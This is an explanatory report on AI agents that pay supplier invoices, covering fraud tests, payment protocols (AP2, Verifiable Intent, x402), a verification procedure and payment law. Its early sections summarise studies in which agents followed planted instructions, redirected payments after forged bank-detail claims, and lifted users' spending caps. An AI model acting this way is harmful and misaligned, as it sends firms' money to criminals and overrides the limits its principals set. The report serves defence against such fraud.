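The newer Flash-Lite model did worse than the older one, so upgrading doesn't guarantee improvement. Opus 5 sometimes treated the unfamiliar brand as suspicious or asked the merchant whether the cheaper product was in stock. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a planted instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 trials but acted on a false claim in 9 of 32. These two rates are only roughly comparable because the scenarios differed.

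Louck and colleagues also tried false claims about the transaction itself, including who should receive the money. This test most closely resembles a forged change of bank details. They ran 24 such scenarios on 27 models, and the models redirected the payment in nearly every trial, 634 times in total. Only Opus 5 pointed out the change to the user. A list of allowed payees would have blocked all 634 payments.

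A signature would not have exposed the fraud, because it proves what the agent bought but not whether the reason for the purchase was true. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) likewise treats the unsigned material an agent reads as a risk separate from the signed records.

A criminal can also give an agent a false reason to ignore a warning sign. In one case from *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), an agent has to flag invoices whose account numbers don't match the supplier's record. The attacker plants a note saying that staff have reviewed the mismatches and that they are left over from a change of banks. A clerk might believe the same note, but an agent may also treat it as one of the firm's own rules.

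A model can run a business profitably and still be poor at avoiding fraud. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run simulated online shops for a year, during which about a quarter of the suppliers turned fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning ¥100,000 into about ¥1.4 million, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first at avoiding it and made a middling profit.

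### How agents differ from clerks

Suppose a criminal sends 10,000 firms a forged request to change bank details, and 2% of clerks fall for it. About 200 firms each lose £23,000, the average loss for a British business, so the criminal takes £4.6 million. Now suppose all the firms use the same agent, and any given email has a 2% chance of fooling it. If the agent always reacts to the same email in the same way, the criminal gets nothing from 98 emails in 100 but £230 million from each of the other two, because every firm is fooled at once.

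The average is the same, but a criminal who subscribes to the same software can test emails privately and send only one that works. Tan and colleagues' software worked much like this. Real models are less consistent, but when Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the more robust models, the attacks worked again at least half the time. The criminal would also need accounts to receive thousands of payments, which banks could notice. And once one firm reports the fraud, the company that makes the agent can fix the flaw for every customer, whereas phishing training hardly changes how often staff click.

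An agent can also pay when no staff are working. If it changes a supplier's details and pays at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and staff notice at 9 a.m. on Monday, the firm's bank sends its alert 55 hours after the money arrived. At the speeds assumed in the earlier example of mules and banks, the banks would not catch up with the money until the 83rd account. A firm can avoid this by making the agent wait a few days before paying a supplier whose details have changed.

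An agent has no record of a supplier's voice or manner unless someone stores one. In Fan and colleagues' simulation, software deleted the oldest messages when the record grew too long, and the agent could keep only 20 notes, including any about dishonest suppliers. A clerk who has known a supplier for years may remember more, but this advantage is small for voices because cloned voices fool most listeners.

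An agent doesn't get tired as a clerk does, so it could investigate the last of a thousand false name-check warnings as carefully as the first. It also has no career to worry about when someone claiming to be the chief executive demands secrecy.

Software can also follow a procedure every time, but only if the procedure is written in ordinary program code. If the firm merely tells the model to confirm new bank details, the model may treat a case as an exception, much as the models in the Cornell Tech and Yale test lifted their spending caps. The firm can remove that discretion with code that saves new details only after a call to the supplier is logged.

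### Whether agents raise or lower the risk

No published test seems to give the same forged invoice to both agents and clerks. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that people fail 9% to 20% of phishing simulations, while email agents can fail more than 97% of the time. But the 97% figure comes from instructions that researchers had optimised to make the agents fail. By contrast, in Tan and colleagues' tests with recipes tuned to other agents, Claude Sonnet 5 caught every email.

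A firm can't easily tell how well an agent will resist deception before buying it. Louck and colleagues found that neither price nor general ability predicted this resistance, and two equally priced models leaked another customer's payment details in 95% and 85% of trials. The maker may also replace the agent's model after the firm has bought it.

The agent's permissions are easier to check. An agent that drafts bills and flags oddities, but can't change bank details or release money, probably lowers the risk. It helps the approver by reviewing bills without tiring, and a criminal who fools it still has to fool a person. But the approver may start accepting whatever it recommends. An agent that can change a supplier's bank details in response to an email and then pay probably raises the risk, even if it uses one of the best current models, because criminals can practice their attacks until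 one works.

The same software could therefore help one firm and harm another. In an eight-person firm where the owner reads the emails, changes suppliers' bank details and makes the payments, an agent that blocks payments to any new account until the owner has phoned the supplier adds a second check. A larger firm that replaces both the clerk and the manager with one agent loses a check it already had.

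## How an agent can verify whom it is paying

An agent that blocks a new account until someone has phoned the supplier relies on a person to verify the account. Google, Mastercard, Visa and the developers of x402, a protocol for paying in cryptocurrency, have published ways for software to prove facts to other software during a payment. Most of this proof is for the seller, and shows that the agent is genuine and that its user agreed to the purchase. A firm worried about paying a criminal needs proof about the seller instead.

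### AP2's signed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. It has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, where two working groups will continue the standard. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a purchase with the user present works like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the items and the price.
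2. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and the payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card. Both contain a fingerprint of the shop's signed record, so nobody can attach the approval to a different basket.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows the user the details. If the user approves, its software signs both mandates.
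4. The company that holds the card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and issues a token for that purchase.
5. The shop compares the checkout mandate with the basket it signed, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that basket.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

A user who will be away signs "open" mandates that set limits and name the agent's public key. The agent later signs "closed" mandates for a specific purchase, and the companies that receive them check that the purchase falls within the limits. In one of AP2's examples, the user allows up to $200 for a particular pair of shoes from one named shop within an hour, and the agent buys them for $199.

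AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so the protocol treats every language model as a potential attacker and requires ordinary program code to do all the checking. This limits what a deceived agent can spend, but someone can still deceive it within those limits. *Beyond the Mandate* lists 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rates eight as high in at least one type of deployment. It demonstrates all eight on a system built for the study, because the researchers found no complete public deployment to test.

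### Verifiable Intent and Trusted Agent Protocol

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and published it in March 2026. It has also gone to the FIDO Alliance. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the way companies communicate what a user has allowed, and Verifiable Intent as the evidence that the user allowed it.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a version 0.1 draft, uses a chain of up to three layers of signatures. The company that issued the card credential signs a statement, valid for about a year, that ties the user to a key on their device. The user signs the agent's limits with that key, and those limits last between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent then signs the final purchase with a signature that lasts about five minutes. Each layer names the key that must sign the next one, so a thief who copied the user's limits couldn't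 use them without the agent's key. Software can enforce limits on the amount, the payee and the shop, but details such as brand, colour and size are only informational.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, instead helps a shop's website tell approved shopping agents apart from search engines and malicious bots. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that an approved agent signs each web request and the shop checks the signature with the agent's public key. According to VentureBeat, the shop or its web host does this using Visa's registry of approved agents. The agent can also send payment details and data that help the shop recognise the customer.

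In an example from Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, the signature on an agent's request covers the website's domain and page, expires after an hour and includes a value that nobody can use twice. A dishonest shop couldn't pass the request on to another shop as its own. But the three questions that Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* sets out to answer are all ones a shop would ask about an agent: whether it is legitimate, whether it acts for a real user, and whether that user told it to buy.

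### Paying a web server with x402

x402 lets software pay for a web page, a piece of data or a service without an account or a card. It takes its name from 402, a web status code meaning "payment required" that went largely unused for decades. Coinbase's *Migration Guide (v1 → v2)*, from the American cryptocurrency company, recommends version 2. x402 describes four steps:

1. The agent requests something, and the server replies with a price and the address of a cryptocurrency wallet.
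2. The agent signs an authorisation that contains both wallet addresses, the amount, a time window and a number that works only once.
3. A company called a facilitator checks the signature and the payer's balance, and checks that the amount and the address match the server's request.
4. The facilitator sends the transfer to the blockchain, and the server delivers.

In the specification's example, the agent pays one US cent in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and the authorisation is valid for about a minute.

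The address check in step 3 confirms only that the money will go where the server asked, even if a criminal runs the server. A change of address is also a weak warning, because version 2 lets a server give a different address for each request, which x402 presents as useful for marketplaces. For the £48,000 firm, by contrast, a new account number is the one clue that a criminal can't remove.

Most of the security flaws researchers have found in x402 hurt sellers and facilitators. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts x402's total use at 130 million transactions and describes, for example, how a buyer can use a payment for one item to obtain another. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang and Yang, 2026) examines 15 facilitators that serve more than 60,000 sellers and describes how attackers can take goods without paying or steal the facilitators' money. Fixing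 these flaws would not help a buyer verify who owns the wallet it is paying.

The four protocols compare as follows:

| Protocol | Who signs | What the signatures cover | Who checks | What happens in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, version 0.2 | The shop, and the user or the agent's maker on the user's behalf. The agent also signs if the user is away | The user's approval, basket, amount and payee, and the agent's key if the user is away | Shop, wallet, payment processor and sometimes the card network | Mandates and receipts serve as evidence, but AP2 sets no rules for deciding |
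| Verifiable Intent, draft 0.1 | Card credential provider and user, and the agent if the user is away | User, basket, amount and payee, and the agent's key if the user is away | Shop and card network | The signatures serve as evidence, but the draft leaves disputes out |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent | The agent and the website, with optional data about the user and payment | Shop or its web host | Presumably Visa's ordinary card rules |
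| x402, version 2 | The payer's wallet | Both wallets, the amount and the time | Facilitator | No card issuer can reverse the payment, though sellers can choose to sign offers and receipts |

### What an agent can learn about the payee

Three of the protocols can put a payee's name or address inside a signature, which stops anyone from altering it later. The signature doesn't establish who the payee is, so the agent needs another source of trust.

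The simplest method is a list of approved payees. A user can sign one as part of an AP2 mandate, and the companies that check the mandate must reject a payment to anyone else. This suits a firm with known suppliers better than a person who asks an agent to find the cheapest shoes anywhere. The plan for version 0.1 of AP2 was for companies to rely on lists that their own staff maintained, and for the agent's maker to decide which shops to support.

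An agent can also identify a shop by its control of a website. AP2 works with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which standardises how agents shop. In the August 2026 version, described in UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the shop publishes its public key at a fixed place on its own website and signs every checkout. The agent's software must verify the signature before showing the checkout to the user. This comes closest to proving to the agent whom it is paying, but it proves only that the checkout came from whoever controls the website. The imaginary Designcroft Ltd could publish a key on its own site and sign every checkout correctly, just as it could pass every email check.

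*AGTP-MERCHANT* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, the body that maintains internet standards, argues that agents can't tell a merchant whose identity someone has verified from one that has only put a service online, and that they have no common way to learn that a payment network has suspended a merchant for fraud. The draft proposes a directory of verified merchants. The directory would work like the systems that vouch for companies, and would depend just as much on careful enrolment.

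Card payments give the agent more protection than these signatures do, because the agent never handles an account number that a forged message could replace. A criminal would have to get a merchant account or direct the agent to a fake shop, and the buyer could then dispute the charge.

Signed mandates might weaken that last protection in some cases. AP2 gives the shop the checkout mandate to use as evidence in a dispute. If a shop tricks an agent into buying an overpriced product within the user's limits, the shop holds cryptographic proof that the user consented. The user could still complain that the goods never arrived or weren't as described, but would find it harder to claim that nobody had authorised the purchase.

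### The gap for supplier invoices

Large invoices are usually paid by bank transfer, but AP2's first versions focus on cards. Bank transfers are on its roadmap, and the format can already accommodate some of them.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* has fields for a payee's identifier, name and, optionally, website, but not for its bank account. Suppose the firm's finance manager signs an open mandate that lets the agent pay the supplier up to £50,000 by Friday. On Monday the forged email persuades the agent to change the supplier's account number in the firm's records. On Friday the agent signs a closed mandate to pay the supplier £48,000. The payee, amount and date all meet the open mandate's terms and every signature is valid, but the bank sends the money to the account number in the altered record.

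An approved list of payees would have stopped the redirected payments in Louck and colleagues' tests because the attacker changed the payee in the payment itself. It would not stop an attacker who leaves the payee the same but changes which account belongs to it.

AP2 would let developers close this gap. They can define new kinds of limit, so a mandate could include a fingerprint of the supplier's confirmed account number. Software that doesn't recognise a limit must reject the payment, so a bank couldn't ignore the new rule by accident. But someone would still have to phone the supplier to confirm the account number before the manager signed the mandate, because the signature would only protect the number from later changes.

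Paying by card would avoid the problem if the supplier accepted cards, but somebody would have to pay the fees. At an assumed 2%, the fee on a £48,000 payment would be £960, as much as 96 calls at £10 each.

### A procedure for the £48,000 invoice

A firm can use an agent for this work today without any new protocol. The aim is to let the model read whatever arrives while keeping it away from anything that decides where money goes. *A2AS* (2025), a design for protecting AI agents, makes similar suggestions for software that reads invoices, including read-only access and a person's confirmation of bank account details. In the £48,000 case the procedure would be:

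1. On Monday the model reads the email and extracts the invoice number, the amount and the account number. It has no permission to edit supplier records, phone numbers or payment limits.
2. Ordinary program code compares the account number with the verified one in the supplier's record. They differ, so the code holds the invoice and opens a request to change the record.
3. A clerk phones the contact on file and asks the supplier to read out its account number. The code accepts the change only with a log entry from a member of staff who has signed in, and the model can't create one.
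4. The code runs a name check on the new account, using the supplier's name from the firm's own records. A close match, no match or no answer stops the change until a person has investigated.
5. A manager approves the change on a screen that shows the old and new accounts, the number the clerk dialled, the name-check result and the original email. The code fetches all of these, so the manager doesn't depend on the model's summary.
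6. The new account stays blocked for two working days. The code then allows only a small test payment until the supplier has confirmed the amount by phone.
7. On Friday, during office hours, the code pays the account in the record. If the firm's bank offers it, the bank also keeps the list of approved accounts and refuses any other.

The forged request fails at step 3, when the supplier says it hasn't changed banks. If the request is genuine, the clerk calls on Monday, the test payment goes out on Wednesday and the supplier gets its £48,000 on time.

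A model might accept a claim in the email that someone has already confirmed the change or that the supplier's phones are out of order. The code doesn't read the email, so it keeps the invoice on hold until the log entry exists.

A new supplier has no verified record to compare with, so the firm has to enrol it as carefully as it would without an agent. The firm could also set a low payment limit for the first month and wait longer before the first large payment. If the supplier needs the money sooner, a person with authority over suppliers should decide, and the firm should record the decision as an exception.

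### How good the evidence is for each step

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, and the support for its parts varies.

| Step | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't edit supplier records | Nearly every model redirected payments after false claims in simulations | Strong for the danger, though simulations had no real money or staff |
| Code enforces the rules | Nine of ten models got round a user's policies and lifted the spending cap in one experiment | Strong |
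| A clerk calls the contact on file | Treasury staff rate it their best control, and it works however good the forgery is | Strong reasoning, but no controlled trial |
| Anything but a name match stops the change | British invoice fraud fell as name checks spread | Moderate for the check, none for such a strict rule |
| New accounts face a delay and a limit | Criminals rely on speed, and money is easier to freeze early | A reasoned proposal |
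| A person approves exceptions | People accept most of what software recommends and miss good forgeries | A reasoned proposal that depends on what the person sees |

At the French rates, 34% of checks return something other than a full match, so under the strict name-check rule 400 changes a year would lead to 136 investigations, or two to three a week. Storing suppliers' exact account names would reduce that number. A person would still have to make all 400 calls, which limits the savings on staff. The agent mainly saves the time that staff spend reading, typing and matching invoices.

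Suppose criminals send 100 forged requests, and the calls and the name check would each catch 80% of them. If the two checks failed independently, only four requests would get past both. But a criminal who can divert a supplier's phone line is probably also more likely to have an account in a matching name. In the worst case, the same 20 requests would get past both checks, and the name check would add nothing to the calls. The test payment wouldn't help much either, because a criminal who answers the supplier's phone can also confirm the amount. The delay might help if the real supplier noticed that it was no longer receiving calls.

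The procedure also does not stop a fraudster whom the firm has enrolled as a supplier. The agent should therefore pay only invoices that match an order, and code can check this too.

### Whether the firm authorised the payment

If the agent pays a criminal anyway, the firm will want to know whether the law treats the payment as the firm's own. British, European and American payment laws mostly predate this kind of software, so the answers below apply older rules to it.

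Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payer authorises a payment by consenting to it in the form agreed with its bank, and it can consent to a series of payments in advance. A firm that connects an agent to its bank account and lets it pay invoices up to £50,000 has probably consented to the £48,000 payment, even though no person saw it. If the agent paid £60,000, the firm could argue that it never consented. The bank would reply that the order came through the agreed login and that it knew nothing of a limit set inside the firm's software. A record of the correct login doesn't necessarily prove consent under these rules, but firms larger than microenterprises can agree to waive that protection.

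The British refund rule for authorised push payment fraud may not cover an eight-person firm that uses an agent, because the criminal deceived software and the owner may never have seen the email. The firm could argue that it acts through its software as it does through a clerk, and that the money went to someone it never meant to pay. That seems the better reading, since otherwise the payment would count as neither unauthorised nor a refundable fraud. But a bank could dispute it until a regulator, the ombudsman or a court settles the question.

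The duty to heed warnings raises a similar problem. If the bank sends a specific fraud warning and the agent dismisses it, the bank could say it warned its customer, and the owner could say nobody told them. A firm can avoid this dispute if its code stops the payment and passes every warning to a person.

EU law uses the same test of consent. For most remote electronic payments, it also requires the bank to tie the customer's approval to a specific amount and payee, a rule that Britain kept. An agent that pays when no one is available to approve the payment therefore needs an exemption. One exemption covers payees on a trusted list that the customer keeps with the bank, if the bank offers one. The customer has to pass the bank's full security check to add a payee, so an agent that can't pass it can't add a criminal. But if the firm has approved the wrong account details for a supplier, the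 bank will still treat the agent's payment to that account as authorised.

Under Article 4A, the American law for business transfers, a company that lets a software agent make payments would usually bear the loss, even for payments that exceeded the agent's authority, as long as the bank had followed the agreed security procedure. The law makes an exception when a thief used nothing the customer controlled, but this would rarely help because the customer controls the agent.

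The customer can also instruct the bank in writing to restrict which payment orders it accepts. The bank may refuse, but if it agrees and then ignores the restriction, the customer has a claim against it. A firm whose bank agrees to pay only listed accounts is therefore better protected than one that gives the same instruction to its agent.

American consumers have a wider right to refunds for unauthorised electronic transfers, but it generally excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave access to the account. It is unclear whether software counts as such a person, and a consumer who gives an agent a bank login should assume that the bank will argue that it does.

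| What happened | UK and EU | US, business transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal deceives the agent, which pays within its limits | Probably authorised, so the firm bears the loss unless a refund rule applies | Authorised, so the firm bears the loss |
| The agent exceeds a limit that only the firm's software knows | Disputable | The firm probably bears the loss |
| The agent exceeds a limit that the bank had agreed to enforce | The firm has a strong claim | The firm has a strong claim |
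| A criminal steals the agent's login and pays directly | Unauthorised, though a larger firm may have given up some protection | The firm probably bears the loss if the bank followed the agreed procedure |

### Who pays if the technology is at fault

The firm may try to recover its loss from the company that made the agent, but whether it can would depend on their contract, and software companies commonly limit what they owe. A maker that promised to confirm new accounts by phone and didn't would be easier to sue than one that promised only to draft bills. The firm should look for such a promise, and for any cap on damages, before it lets the agent make payments.

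Card networks have begun to describe the problem but have not settled it. Mastercard lists the risks for each company in a purchase by an agent and calls liability in disputes "ambiguous", but its draft leaves out dispute resolution and compliance with payment law. AP2 names the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer among those who might be accountable, and aims only to supply evidence to help payment networks decide who is. Kaushik argues that regulators and those who settle disputes will still need to know what the user authorised and whether the agent stayed within it.

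Signed mandates should work well for those two questions. In the £48,000 case, they would show that the manager authorised a payment to the supplier and that the agent stayed within its limits, although the money went to a criminal. A useful record would also have to include the account number, who confirmed it and how, all of which are already in the log of the phone call.
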